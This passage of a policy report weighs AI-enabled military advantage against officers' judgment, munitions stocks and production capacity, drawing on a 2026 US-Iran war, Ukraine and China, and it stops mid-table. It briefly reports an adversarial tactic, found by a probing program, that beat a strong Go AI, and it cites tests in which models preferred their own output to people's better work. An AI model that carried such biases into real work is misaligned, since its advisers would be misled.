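American officers have planned and run large operations, from the bombing of Iraq to the war with Iran. Under the doctrine of "mission command", commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and let them decide how, even when orders are late or incomplete. Adam Ropelewski argues in the Modern War Institute's journal that this culture is an advantage that AI should support, and warns that leaders who rely on software recommendations could lose initiative. American judgment can also deteriorate. The Minab strike exposed one failure to stop and check. In February 2025 Hegseth dismissed the most senior lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, whose staffs advise commanders on rules of engagement.

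China's armed forces belong to the Communist Party, and loyalty to the party comes first. Most units have a commander and a political commissar of equal rank, and party committees settle important matters together. In *The Chinese Military's Doubtful Combat Readiness* (January 2025), Timothy Heath of RAND argued that the forces exist mainly to keep the party in power and noted that they spend up to 40 percent of training time on political subjects. China's own leaders have complained for a decade about officers who lack judgment or closely related skills. The "five incapables", as they call them, cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises.

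Purges have made the problem worse in China. In 2022 six generals sat with Xi Jinping on the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces. By the end of January 2026 the party had removed or begun investigating five of them, including Zhang Youxia, who fought in the border conflict with Vietnam and was one of the few senior commanders with combat experience. Officers who have watched this may prefer to wait for orders and be slow to report that a system or plan has failed. The purges might help in the long run by removing corrupt officers who bought their promotions, but for the next few years they probably leave China short of people who are both experienced and willing to make decisions.

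Ukraine gives its units more freedom than either. Frontline units use software such as Delta and Kropyva to combine reports from drones and other sensors, and Silver and colleagues note that Palantir engineers have worked inside some of these units. Ukraine also combines central and local judgment in an unusual way. Drone units earn points for strikes they can prove on video and exchange the points for new drones in an online market. In 2025 a destroyed tank earned 40 points. The government at first awarded six points for hitting a Russian soldier, and later 12.

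Those point values are payoffs in the economists' sense. The ministry decides what each kind of target is worth, and each crew decides which ones it can reach. When the ministry doubled the points for infantry, it changed the priorities of hundreds of units without issuing an order. But crews may chase points, and some soldiers have complained about units hitting disabled vehicles to claim the reward. The scheme also works only where a camera can confirm the result, so it does little for harder choices, such as whether to hold a town. Some Ukrainian officers have criticised senior commanders for making those choices in the old Soviet style, with little room for argument.

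### Whether central control could be an advantage

China's system may have strengths that this comparison leaves out. A party that controls the armed forces can order them to share data, close an obsolete headquarters or adopt a common system, and nobody can sue or lobby to stop it. Xi announced a reorganisation in late 2013, and by February 2016 China had replaced its seven military regions with five theatre commands. The comparable American reform, the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, passed four years after the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff called for change.

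But a military can reorganise quickly and still do it badly. China created a Strategic Support Force for space, cyber and electronic warfare at the end of 2015 and abolished it in April 2024. Creating new units also does little to teach officers to act without permission.

Central control would matter less if China could make most of its judgments in advance. An attack on Taiwan would begin with fixed targets such as runways, radars and ports, which Chinese planners have had decades to study. They could set the priorities and limits beforehand and let software run much of the first day. AI might appeal to the party because software applies the leadership's rules and has no political ambitions. China's weakness in case-by-case judgment would show later, if the landing went wrong and local commanders had to improvise.

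Authoritarian armies can also learn to delegate. The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge describes in *The Dictator's Army* (2015) how Saddam Hussein promoted loyal officers and restricted training because he feared a coup. In the late 1980s, after years of war with Iran, serious defeats and the prospect of losing persuaded him to relax these controls for some of his best units, and they fought much better. A regime in a six-week war may not have time to make the same change.

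Experienced officers are harder to copy than rules, because rules can be stolen as files while an army needs about 20 years to turn a lieutenant into a colonel. Case-by-case judgment is therefore a more durable advantage than good data, which lose value within months in fast-moving kinds of fighting. Judgment is also much harder to measure before a war. The Russian army looked better organised in January 2022, before it invaded Ukraine, than it did that March, and estimates of the Chinese military's judgment could be too high or too low.

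### How opponents attack judgment

An enemy who cannot match an army's software can still make that army's decisions harder. In 1991, Iraq fired about 40 Scud missiles at Israel, which was not fighting. Saddam hoped that Israel would retaliate and that Arab states would then leave the American-led coalition. The missiles did little military damage, but the coalition diverted many aircraft to hunt for the mobile launchers, largely to persuade Israel to stay out. A later US Air Force study found no firm proof that aircraft had destroyed any of the launchers. Modern AI would probably have found more of them, but the coalition would still have had to decide how many aircraft to divert to keep Israel out of the war.

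The morally hard targets that Goldfarb and Lindsay expect have precedents too. In Afghanistan, the Taliban often fired from houses with families inside. In July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the NATO-led force, restricted air strikes on homes because civilian deaths were turning Afghans against it. Some American soldiers complained that the restriction left them without support. The Taliban had raised C in the firing rule, and a more accurate p would not have solved the problem, because the fighters really were in the houses.

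Alliances give opponents more people to influence. During NATO's bombing of Serbia in 1999, several governments reviewed sensitive targets, and France objected to some, including bridges in Belgrade. AI can propose many more targets in a day, but it cannot make allied governments agree on them. Iran's strikes on data centres in the Emirates and Bahrain also made hosting American forces riskier, whether or not that was their purpose.

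Disinformation can also mislead the people who make decisions. In March 2022 a fake video showed President Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to surrender. It failed because it was crude and Zelensky quickly denied it. A more convincing false order, sent to one isolated unit during a jamming attack, might do better. Delegation protects against this to some extent, since a unit used to acting on its own has less need to obey a strange message. But it also gives an attacker many more people to deceive. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* (Brenner 2026) adds that AI will not stop politicians from bending intelligence to suit themselves, so judgment can also suffer without enemy action.

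If a government cared less about civilians, its officers would face fewer hard moral choices and its software could run with looser limits. Israel's experience in Gaza suggests that allies may respond by restricting arms supplies. The United States held back a shipment of 2,000-pound bombs in May 2024, Britain suspended about 30 arms export licences that September, and Germany stopped approving exports of weapons that Israel could use in Gaza in August 2025. The pressure was limited, because Germany lifted its restrictions within months and American deliveries mostly continued. A state that depended more on foreign weapons and had less sympathetic suppliers could lose the means to strike the targets its software had found.

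## Capacity to act: weapons, production and logistics

Even a state that makes its own weapons can run out of them, and better prediction makes that happen sooner if software finds targets faster than factories replace missiles. The American campaign against Iran is the best test so far. The United States began it with good AI and a large stock of precision weapons, against an enemy that could do little to stop its aircraft.

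### Five thousand targets a day

American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the 38 days before the ceasefire of 8 April, or about 340 a day. According to a White House count cited by the Arms Control Association, these included more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 targets in Iran's industrial base. The pace was fastest at the start. In *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research organisation, puts the first day's total at more than 1,000 targets, ten times what American forces could manage before they had the Maven software.

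A much larger number, 5,000 targets a day, often appears beside these as the rate Maven now makes possible. It almost certainly measures something different, so the comparison doesn't show that American forces used only about 7 percent of their targeting capacity. The 5,000 comes from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. The Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, summarising an extract in WIRED, describes it as targets hit and attributes it to officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery. The website AI Directory describes it as potential targets developed, which is far more plausible because at 5,000 hits a day the whole campaign would have taken less than three days.

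The other figures are also imprecise. Kane and Chaudhry count about 1,000 first-day targets that the software helped to "generate and prioritize", which does not mean that all of them were struck. DefenseScoop quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying "13,000 targets in 38 days", while Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports 13,000 airstrikes. One target can take several bombs, so neither figure is the number of weapons used.

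With those cautions, the software could probably propose targets more than ten times as fast as American forces struck them. That doesn't prove they were short of weapons. They may have lacked aircraft, officers to approve strikes, or targets worth hitting, since Iran had only so many radars and command posts. Any of these shortages could explain why the average fell to about 320 targets a day after the first day. Missile stocks are better evidence of whether weapons were short.

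### What the campaign used up

The most widely cited estimates of those stocks come from Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel, and Chris Park at CSIS. They add up the deliveries in public budget documents, then subtract what earlier wars used and 5 percent for training and testing. The Pentagon keeps the real figures secret and, as Army Times (2026) notes, has not confirmed these estimates.

| Missile | Use | Stock before the war | After the fighting | Back to prewar stock |
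|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | Shoots down aircraft and missiles | 2,330 | 759 to 827 left in late July | 2029 or later |
| THAAD | Shoots down ballistic missiles, at greater height | 452 | 234 to 278 left in late July | End of 2029 |
| Tomahawk | Hits targets on land from ships and submarines | About 3,000 | More than 1,000 fired by the April ceasefire | Late 2030 |

The July figures are the latest revision, which Korte (2026) reported in the newspaper Stars and Stripes. The prewar Patriot figure dates from April and comes from The Kyiv Independent's *War in Iran has used up half of US Patriot and THAAD*. The prewar Tomahawk figure is only inferred from CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions*, which puts their use at about a third of the stock.

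The THAAD row shows how uncertain these estimates are. In April, CSIS estimated that the United States had started with 360 interceptors and fired between 190 and 290, or more than half. In July it raised the starting stock to 452, so the net fall is now less than half. The revision may partly reflect newer budget documents, which showed deliveries where older ones had projected none. The net fall also understates how many interceptors were fired, because new ones arrived during the war.

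The dates in the last column come from CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*. Axios' *Iran war drives multi-year missile defense gap* (2026) pointed out in May that they depended on the fighting not resuming. The fighting resumed in July, so the dates are probably too early.

The United States had bought an average of 86 Tomahawks a year over the previous decade, so it fired nearly 12 years' worth in less than six weeks.

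The location of missiles matters as well as their number. A destroyer or cruiser carries between 10 and 61 Tomahawks and has to return to port to reload. CSIS's *Last Rounds?* suggests the thousand or so fired may have been nearly all those available in the region, although about two-thirds of the total stock remained elsewhere.

### Why the stocks were enough this time

Even so, Cancian and Park concluded in April that the United States had enough missiles for any plausible course of this war, and that the danger was in the next one. Their conclusion is consistent with the table because most of the bombing did not need the scarce missiles. American forces fired more than 1,000 Tomahawks and about 1,100 JASSMs, stealthy cruise missiles launched from aircraft. Even if each had hit a different target, they would account for only about one target in six.

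Once the long-range missiles had destroyed most of Iran's air defences, aircraft could fly close enough to drop ordinary bombs with guidance kits. A JASSM costs $2.6 million, while a bomb with a kit costs less than $100,000, carries the same 1,000-pound payload and is also accurate. The United States has plenty of these bombs.

Defence also became easier because Iran launched fewer drones and missiles. CSIS counted more than 2,000 Iranian drones and 500 ballistic missiles launched in the first four days. A week into the war, Iran's drone launches had fallen by 83 percent and its missile launches by 90 percent. American and Israeli strikes on launchers surely caused some of that fall, though Iran may also have been saving missiles for later.

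When the fighting resumed in July, Iran launched at a lower rate than before the ceasefire. Still, CSIS's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* warned that commanders might have to take more risks in choosing which missiles to intercept. Mike Waltz, the American ambassador to the United Nations, told NBC News that the military had everything it needed.

China would be a much harder opponent than Iran. It has strong air defences, so American aircraft could not count on getting close enough to drop cheap bombs, and it has thousands of missiles, so the demand for interceptors would not fall after a week. The Iran war left the American stock of long-range anti-ship missiles mostly intact, but that stock was never large. In a 2023 CSIS study, Seth Jones estimated that the United States would run out of some of these missiles in less than a week of fighting over Taiwan.

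In the Iran war, the supply of a few kinds of missile came close to limiting what an army could do, but the supply of weapons in general did not limit it. In a war against China, the supply of those missiles would limit almost everything an army did.

### What the bombing achieved

American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many senior commanders, and broke up Iran's air defences. Trump had demanded "unconditional surrender", but the government survived under Khamenei's son and Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz to most shipping. According to The Straits Times' *Trump wants to leave the Iran war behind. That won't happen soon* (2026), most analysts thought by July that Trump had been unable to reach many of his goals, which kept changing.

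The ceasefire of 8 April did not lead to a settlement. Talks failed within days, and the United States began a naval blockade. The two governments signed a memorandum to end the war on 17 June, but the truce collapsed on 8 July after Iran attacked commercial ships in the strait. By late August, Washington was moving from bombing to economic pressure, and Iran's nuclear programme was still unresolved (Ben Ari, 2026, *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted*). In the autumn, the Houthis, Iran's allies in Yemen, attacked Saudi airports and oil facilities. The Republicans lost control of Congress in November, partly because of the war.

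Nakhoul and Irish (2026), in *Trump and Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens*, report that by mid-November Trump had come to believe that more bombing would not change the outcome and might provoke attacks on Gulf energy sites. He may be changing his mind again. The Delaware Dispatch's *270 days, 23 U.S. dead, 2 carriers* (2026) cites a New York Times report that he was weighing a new round of extensive strikes, and quotes him as saying "we'll see what happens after January 1".

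If Trump was right in November, having the weapons to hit 5,000 targets a day would not have helped much. Iran could keep the war going without matching American targeting. Tankers have to pass through a narrow strait and American bases don't move, so Iran could predict where both would be without AI. It needed only enough drones, missiles and mines to keep insurers and shipowners afraid. This cheaper capacity to act has lasted nine months.

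### Why missiles take years

After Congress funds a batch of JASSMs, CSIS estimates that the Pentagon takes about six months to sign the contract, the manufacturer takes another 36 to deliver the first missile, and the rest of the batch arrives over the next 11. The whole process takes 53 months, or nearly four and a half years. Cancian and Park think the shortage is now of time rather than money, since both parties in Congress have supported the spending.

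The delays go back to choices American governments made decades ago. After the Cold War they planned for short wars against Iraq or North Korea. In 1993 the Pentagon told defence companies to merge or find other business, and the number of prime aerospace and defence contractors fell from 51 to five. The survivors organised their factories for steady peacetime output, with little spare capacity. Missiles also do badly when they compete with ships and aircraft for funding, because ships and aircraft are visible for 30 years while missiles sit in storage.

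The Pentagon is now trying to reverse this. Lockheed Martin makes about 650 of the newest Patriot interceptors a year and intends to reach 2,000 by 2030. In July the Army gave it a seven-year contract worth up to $58.6 billion. Lockheed also plans to raise its capacity for THAAD interceptors from 96 a year to 400. RTX intends to raise Tomahawk production from fewer than 200 a year to more than 1,000.

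How much this matters depends on how long a war lasts. An army that starts with S missiles and receives r a year can fire S + r·T in a war of T years. The United States had about 800 Patriot missiles in July and keeps roughly half of current output, or 325 a year. The last column shows what it would have if Lockheed were already making 2,000 a year and American forces received them all.

| Length of war | Patriots available at 325 a year | Patriots available at 2,000 a year |
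|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 837 | 1,031 |
| One year | 1,125 | 2,800 |
| Three years | 1,775 | 6,800 |

In a six-week war, missile supply depends almost entirely on the existing stock, and a sixfold increase in production raises the supply by less than a quarter. In a three-year war, the same increase nearly quadruples it. AI hardly affects this calculation unless it speeds up factories or helps a force use fewer missiles.

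### Cheap weapons in large numbers

An army that can't get enough expensive missiles may be able to get many cheap ones. Michael Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon until 2024, argued that year in Foreign Affairs that war has entered an age of "precise mass". Armies used to choose between many inaccurate weapons and a few accurate ones. Satellite navigation, commercial electronics and AI now let them build weapons that are both accurate and cheap enough to lose.

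Ukraine and Russia have gone furthest in mass-producing drones. Ukraine made about 2.2 million in 2024 and planned to buy 4.5 million in 2025, mostly small ones steered by a pilot over a video link. In early 2026 a Ukrainian security official said the industry could make more than eight million a year if it had enough money. Russia concentrates more on long-range attack drones based on the Iranian Shahed. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said in January 2026 that Russia was making about 400 of these a day and aimed for 1,000. Both men had reasons to give high figures, the first to attract investors and Syrskyi to get more air defences. But Russia has often sent several hundred of these drones at Ukraine in a single night, which makes Syrskyi's figure of 400 a day believable.

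The American plans are smaller. The United States copied the Shahed to make LUCAS, a drone that costs $35,000 and flies about 500 miles. It used some against Iran, but too few to match Iranian or Russian salvos. On 13 May 2026 the Pentagon announced framework agreements for 10,000 low-cost cruise missiles, which Small Wars Journal's *Part 4* (2026) calls a good start. Russia would make that many Shaheds in 25 days at the rate Syrskyi gave. The Pentagon also planned to start in 2026 with 30,000 small drones at about $5,000 each, and to reach 150,000 in a later round at less than half that price.

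Cheap weapons can't replace expensive ones everywhere. One JASSM costs as much as 74 LUCAS drones, which together carry almost three times as much explosive. But each drone carries only 40 pounds, and 74 small explosions on the roof of a deep bunker do less damage than one large explosion inside it. Range is an even greater limit. The drones that dominate the front in Ukraine fly about 20 miles, so they were no use to the Americans over Iran and would be little use across the Pacific, except to troops already ashore.

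China is best placed to make weapons in bulk. It produces nearly 30 percent of the world's manufacturing output, compared with about 17 percent for the United States, and the Chinese company DJI dominates the civilian drone market. In 2024 Chinese yards built more than half of the world's new merchant shipping by tonnage, while American yards built about 0.1 percent. The US Office of Naval Intelligence has estimated that China's shipbuilding capacity is more than 200 times America's.

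These figures overstate China's lead in weapons. A yard that builds container ships can't switch to submarines in a year, and a phone factory doesn't make rocket motors. China's missile production capacity is secret. But in a long war, China could probably replace sunk ships and spent drones much faster than the United States, because it has so many welders, electronics plants and dry docks.

### Whether better prediction saves weapons

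A serious counterargument is that AI makes weapons less scarce by helping forces waste fewer of them. Andy Markoff fought at Mosul in 2016 with the US Marine Raiders, who had thousands of possible targets and few weapons to hit them with, so he constantly had to work out whether a target was worth a strike (Terrill, 2026, *Defense startup's AI aims to make every munition count*). His company, Smack Technologies, now sells software meant to help commanders choose targets and the order in which to hit them. The company's own claims are not much evidence, but the idea that better targeting saves weapons is sound.

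The order in which a force strikes its targets can matter as much as which targets it chooses. Suppose it has to hit 1,000 targets, 100 of which are air defence sites. If it doesn't know which ones those are, it has to fire long-range missiles at everything, using 1,000 JASSMs at a cost of $2.6 billion. If it does know, it can fire 100 JASSMs at the air defences and then hit the rest with bombs, for about $350 million, saving 900 scarce missiles. American forces followed roughly this sequence over Iran, though they also had the aircraft to exploit it.

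Defenders can save weapons in a similar way. Suppose each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of hitting. If a battery fires two at every incoming missile, 4 in 100 missiles get through. If it fires one, checks the result, and fires a second only after a miss, the same number get through, but it uses an average of 1.2 interceptors per missile instead of 2. If software predicts that 30 of every 100 missiles will land in empty desert, the battery doesn't need to fire at those.

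| How the battery fires | Interceptors used per 100 incoming missiles | Incoming missiles that 800 interceptors can deal with |
|---|---|---|
| Two at once at every missile | 200 | 400 |
| A second only after a miss | 120 | 667 |
| The same, ignoring the 30 harmless ones | 84 | 952 |

Better prediction more than doubles what a stock of interceptors can do. Israel's Iron Dome already saves interceptors by ignoring rockets that it predicts will land harmlessly. A Patriot battery often can't save them by firing once and checking for a hit before firing again, because a ballistic missile may arrive before there is time for another shot.

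The saving is also limited. Even with perfect interceptors and perfect information, the battery would need 70 interceptors for every 100 missiles, and its 800 would run out after 1,143 missiles. This is again the case of σ below 1, in which no amount of prediction can replace interceptors that have run out.

Drones may have the most to gain from better guidance. In February 2025 Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence research institute, reported that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets. If guidance software raised the success rate from 30 to 60 percent, the same factories would produce twice as many hits. Satellite and laser guidance gave bombs most of this gain decades ago, and a bomb that already lands within a few metres can't become much more accurate. American aircraft flew hundreds of sorties against the Thanh Hoa bridge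 in North Vietnam without bringing it down, then wrecked it in one raid with laser-guided bombs in 1972.

Better prediction can also increase the use of weapons. An army that can see a thousand targets may feel bound to hit them, and the first day in Iran somewhat fits that pattern. The Pentagon seems to have noticed the problem. Croxton reports that the war revealed a need for better planning based on a 90-day outlook, and that officials are extending Maven to logistics and supply chains. Software that forecast in week one how many missiles would be left in week twelve might save more of them than software that found more targets.

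Prediction that saves weapons favours a state only while its rival lacks it, or when the rival wastes a smaller share of its weapons and so gains less. If the same methods double the effect of 800 interceptors on one side and 400 on the other, the first side keeps its two-to-one advantage.

### How opponents attack supply

The easiest way to disable an air defence battery may be to destroy its radar. A THAAD battery has six launchers with eight interceptors each, and a single radar guides all 48. Destroying that radar would put all of them out of use, nearly a fifth of the interceptors America had left in July. The United States has received only 13 of these radars. Small Wars Journal (2026) points out that a few stray missiles could cut that to ten or fewer, and replacing radars probably takes even longer than replacing interceptors. Iran seems to have understood this. The Washington Post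 found from satellite images that Iranian strikes had damaged or destroyed at least 228 structures or pieces of equipment at American bases, including radars.

Cheap drones such as the Shahed, which costs about $50,000, also use up interceptors. Defenders typically shot at them with air-to-air missiles, some of which cost about $1 million, or with aircraft guns. According to CSIS, American forces rarely fired Patriots at drones, though Gulf states may have done so in the first days. Ballistic missiles drained the Patriot stock. Most accounts of the war cite the 80-to-1 cost ratio between a Patriot interceptor, at about $4 million, and a Shahed, but that ratio is misleading because the two rarely met.

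The United States didn't have enough cheap interceptors to avoid spending twenty times a drone's price to shoot it down. That is a bad rate, but the cost of an interceptor should be compared with the value of what it protects. Spending $1 million to save a radar is a good trade as long as the defender has another missile for the next drone. The defender is in trouble when the missiles run out, whatever they cost, and then the number of drones the attacker can build matters more than their price.

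Armies can also attack the platforms that carry weapons. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked bombers on several airfields with 117 small drones that it had smuggled into Russia in lorries. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and about ten of those destroyed. Some were of a type that Russia no longer builds, so drones costing at most a few thousand dollars each destroyed launchers that Russia cannot replace.

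Factories are harder to hide than launchers and take longer to rebuild. The United States hit 1,450 industrial targets in Iran for this reason, and Ukraine has repeatedly sent long-range drones to attack the plant in Tatarstan where Russia builds its Shahed drones. The plant has kept working, and Russian output has risen, which suggests that drones with light warheads can interrupt production at a large factory but not shut it down.

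A supplier can do similar damage by restricting or delaying deliveries. Ukrainian drone makers depend on Chinese motors, batteries and magnets, and China tightened its export controls on some drone parts in 2024. American allies face a milder version of the problem because they have to queue for weapons. Japan may have to wait longer for the 400 Tomahawks it ordered, and Switzerland has threatened to buy a different air defence system after a delay to its Patriots. Volodymyr Zelensky has complained that every Patriot missile fired in the Middle East is one that Ukraine can't have.

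### How far capacity can decide advantage

Long-range missiles and interceptors are scarce. Guided bombs are not, at least for the United States, but they are useful only to a force that can fly over the enemy. The same American stockpile might therefore be ample against Iran but too small against China.

Capacity is also very unequal, and no state leads in all of it. The United States has the bombers, tankers and bases to deliver weapons anywhere, and more recent practice at it than any other state. China has the factories and shipyards, and it would fight near home. Russia and Ukraine make far more attack drones than richer countries do. Most other states buy their best weapons abroad, and their suppliers can decide to serve other buyers first.

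Rivals can copy some weapons faster than others. The design of a cheap drone spreads quickly, as the Shahed's did from Iran to Russia and then to the United States. Building up large numbers takes longer. Russia began using Iranian-made Shaheds in the autumn of 2022 and needed about three years to reach 400 a day. Restoring a stock of advanced missiles takes three to five years even for a country that already makes them, and the new production lines will take five to seven years to reach full capacity. Building shipyards and training their workers takes longer still.

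These periods are much longer than the four to eight months by which open-weight models trailed the frontier in 2026, and longer than most data stay useful in a fast-changing war. They are shorter than the 20 years it takes to make a colonel. But a rival can count missiles and dry docks beforehand, which it can't do for good judgment, so it has a better chance of noticing this gap and starting to close it.

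## Whether AI will supply the complements as well

Good officers and missile factories are valuable complements only while AI can't do their work. This report has so far mostly treated AI as a tool for prediction, which describes the image-sorting software of 2018 well. The leading models of late 2026 also write software, draft plans and work as agents, carrying out long sequences of steps towards a goal with little supervision. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) cites research by METR, which tests AI models, showing that the length of task that models could complete doubled about every seven months and reached 15 minutes by February 2025. The best models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

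AI could take over a complement by learning to predict what a commander would choose, by drafting and comparing whole plans, or by designing and building weapons. If a model learned to judge well, rival states could probably download a similar one within months, but they would still need factories to benefit from a model that can run them.

### Learning what a commander would choose

A commander's next decision is missing information, so software can try to predict it like anything else. Suppose an officer has reviewed several thousand flagged vehicles, firing at those the software rated 91 percent or above and holding fire at 88 percent or below. The officer's threshold lies somewhere between the two. Under the firing rule the threshold equals C/(B + C), which rearranges to

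C/B = threshold/(1 − threshold)

The officer must therefore regard a mistaken strike as between 7.3 and 10.1 times as bad as a successful one is good, though the officer may never have put a number on that judgment. A model trained on those records could treat similar vehicles the same way and apply one general's standards in fifty command posts at once.

This stops working when the records mix different goals. Suppose half of them come from an officer who fires only at vehicles rated 90 percent or higher, and half from one who fires at 50 percent or higher. The records will show the army firing at half of the vehicles rated 70 percent. A perfect model would therefore predict a 50 percent chance of firing at such a vehicle, which doesn't settle whether to fire. Somebody has to decide which officer the model should imitate.

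More records don't help when leaders disagree. Suppose three ministers have to choose between bombing, a blockade and talks. The first prefers them in that order. The second prefers the blockade, then talks, then bombing, and the third prefers talks, then bombing, then the blockade. Two of the three prefer bombing to a blockade, two prefer a blockade to talks, and two prefer talks to bombing. The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. Software given every minister's preferences could predict every vote, but no option would win a majority against both of the others. The result depends on which pair they vote on first, and so on who has the authority to set the agenda.

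A model that learns a government's judgment from past decisions can also go wrong when the situation changes. Suppose a government regards a mistaken strike as nine times as bad as a successful one is good, so it fires only when it is at least 90 percent sure of a target. If ceasefire talks open on Tuesday and a mistake becomes 99 times as bad, the threshold rises to 99 percent. A model trained on decisions up to Monday would keep firing at targets between 90 and 99 percent, and more data from before Tuesday would only reinforce the old threshold. An officer could correct a modern model by typing one sentence, but the government would first have to decide how bad a mistake had become.

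Lindsay similarly argues that AI can automate only decisions that somebody can write down in advance, which excludes an organisation's mission and values. Ride-sharing companies, for example, automated routes and bills but left drivers to deal with crowded kerbs.

Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, argue that machine learning cannot do the reasoning that command requires. Machine learning generalises from past cases, which is induction. Command needs abduction, which is finding the best explanation for a particular set of facts. If an enemy's radios fall silent, for example, a commander has to work out whether the enemy is retreating, out of power or about to attack. Hunter and Bowen think no amount of data or computing power will turn induction into abduction. The Modern War Institute's *Neocentaur* quotes them with approval and also treats human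 thinking as the essence of command.

The strong version of their claim is now hard to defend. AI systems have since produced original proofs on long-standing open problems in mathematics, as Binder (2026) notes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, which takes more than repeating old patterns. Intelligence officers also rely on induction. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process* counts the analysis of recent enemy operations, which is inductive, among the foundations of military intelligence. But unlike a proof, which a computer can check, a guess about an enemy general's intentions can't be checked until he acts.

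Enemies will also look for situations the machine was not trained on, as the Marines with the cardboard box did. In 2023 an amateur Go player, Kellin Pelrine, beat one of the strongest Go programs in 14 games out of 15. He used a slow encircling tactic, which another program had found by probing for weaknesses and which an ordinary human player would have noticed.

### Drafting and comparing plans

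In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a set of AI agents that continuously search intelligence and operational systems. The agents turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The software does not select or strike targets on its own. The announcement gave no figures on how good the options are.

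Even if software offered three excellent plans for attacking a missile base and predicted the results of each perfectly, someone would still have to compare them.

| Plan | Chance of destroying the base | Long-range missiles used | Civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 20 | 12 |
| B | 80% | 30 | 2 |
| C | 60% | 5 | 1 |

If destroying the base is worth 100 points and each missile and each death subtracts 1, Plan A ranks first with 58. If each death subtracts 4, Plan C ranks first with 51 and Plan A falls to last with 22. If each death still subtracts 4 but missiles are plentiful and subtract only 0.2 each, Plan B ranks first with 66. The predictions are the same in all three cases. To rank the plans, the software needs a weight for missiles and a weight for lives, and if nobody sets them, it will use whatever weights its developers or training data happened to imply.

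*Neocentaur* uses "minotaur" for a team in which the machine leads and people follow, and warns of a natural drift towards such teams. A commander in a hurry may never notice the drift. The Modern War Institute article would allow minotaur teams in tactics and operations only when a commander deliberately orders them, and never in strategy.

Measured gains in planning are smaller than "seconds" suggests. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a Breaking Defense item, reports that planning teams with AI agents completed mission analysis 36 percent faster than control groups, and that their work was at least as good. The figure appears beside an advertisement for an eBook by Scale AI, which sells such agents to the Pentagon, and the summary does not name the organisation that ran the tests. If mission analysis takes 10 hours of a 30-hour planning cycle, doing it in 36 percent less time shortens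 the whole cycle by 12 percent. According to the same item, agents can build a simulation of an operation in hours instead of weeks, which would matter more to a headquarters that usually has to plan without one.

Epoch AI has tested models on work its own employees do, which is closer to staff work in a military headquarters than most benchmarks are. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) describes tasks such as graphic design and planning a research project, graded by the standards Epoch applies to people. In October the two best models scored 65 percent on average. In November Epoch tested six models, including two newer ones. None met the standard for an employee on any task, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two roughly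 tie on Epoch's general index.

The kinds of mistake the models made matter more here than their scores. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, struggled to pick out the key findings and preferred their own output to better work by people. A staff officer with those habits would choose poorly between plans, however quickly the plans arrived. But two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre, which is close to what an intelligence analyst does with a satellite image. The top score also rose 17 points in about three weeks, if the two rounds are comparable, so these tests are weak evidence of what AI will be able to do in 2028.

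Agents that write software weaken one old argument against automating war. Lindsay recounts how David Parnas, a computer scientist, resigned in 1985 from a panel advising on President Reagan's missile defence plan. Parnas argued that nobody can write fire-control software without assuming what enemy weapons look like, and that the enemy can change them on the day of battle. Other military software became reliable only because people kept repairing it in the field, and programmers sometimes flew out to ships by helicopter to do so. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for that. But according to Binder, researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. A ship could now carry an AI agent that repairs its software. Repairs that used to take days might take minutes, though somebody would still have to notice that the system was doing the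 wrong thing.

Keeping track of how every agent performs could be difficult with hundreds running at once. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* cites a Pentagon intelligence security official, not directly involved with Agent Network, who called this a major challenge. It also cites a more basic objection from Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, or piece of text, it produces, so Sikka argues that it must go wrong on tasks that need more computation than its answer allows. An agent can often avoid this limit by writing and running an ordinary program, so the objection is weaker for agents than for chatbots.

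### Designing and building weapons

AI could make weapons less scarce by designing better ones or by speeding up production. Faster design would do little for the present shortages. The 53 months between funding a batch of JASSM cruise missiles and receiving the last one include no design work, because the missile is already designed. Even if AI designed a better missile overnight, it would still need contracts, parts and a production line.

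Weapons made of software are the exception, because a new guidance program can reach every drone in an army within a day and a cyberattack needs no factory. In 2026, the American government put temporary export controls on Claude Fable 5 within days of its release because of the model's hacking ability.

Robots might do the factory work, but they are starting from a low base. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots and 570,000 robotic arms in 2025. In April they judged that most humanoids could not do much useful work and that buyers mainly wanted them for research or marketing. By November, in a proof of concept, Google DeepMind had a humanoid picking and packing car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96 percent success rate. If each attempt takes a minute, that robot fails about every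 25 minutes, so somebody has to stay nearby. That is close to good enough for packing parts but far from good enough for building rocket motors, where one bad seal can destroy the missile.

The best estimates of how fast AI could expand production start from different assumptions.

| Estimate | Main assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
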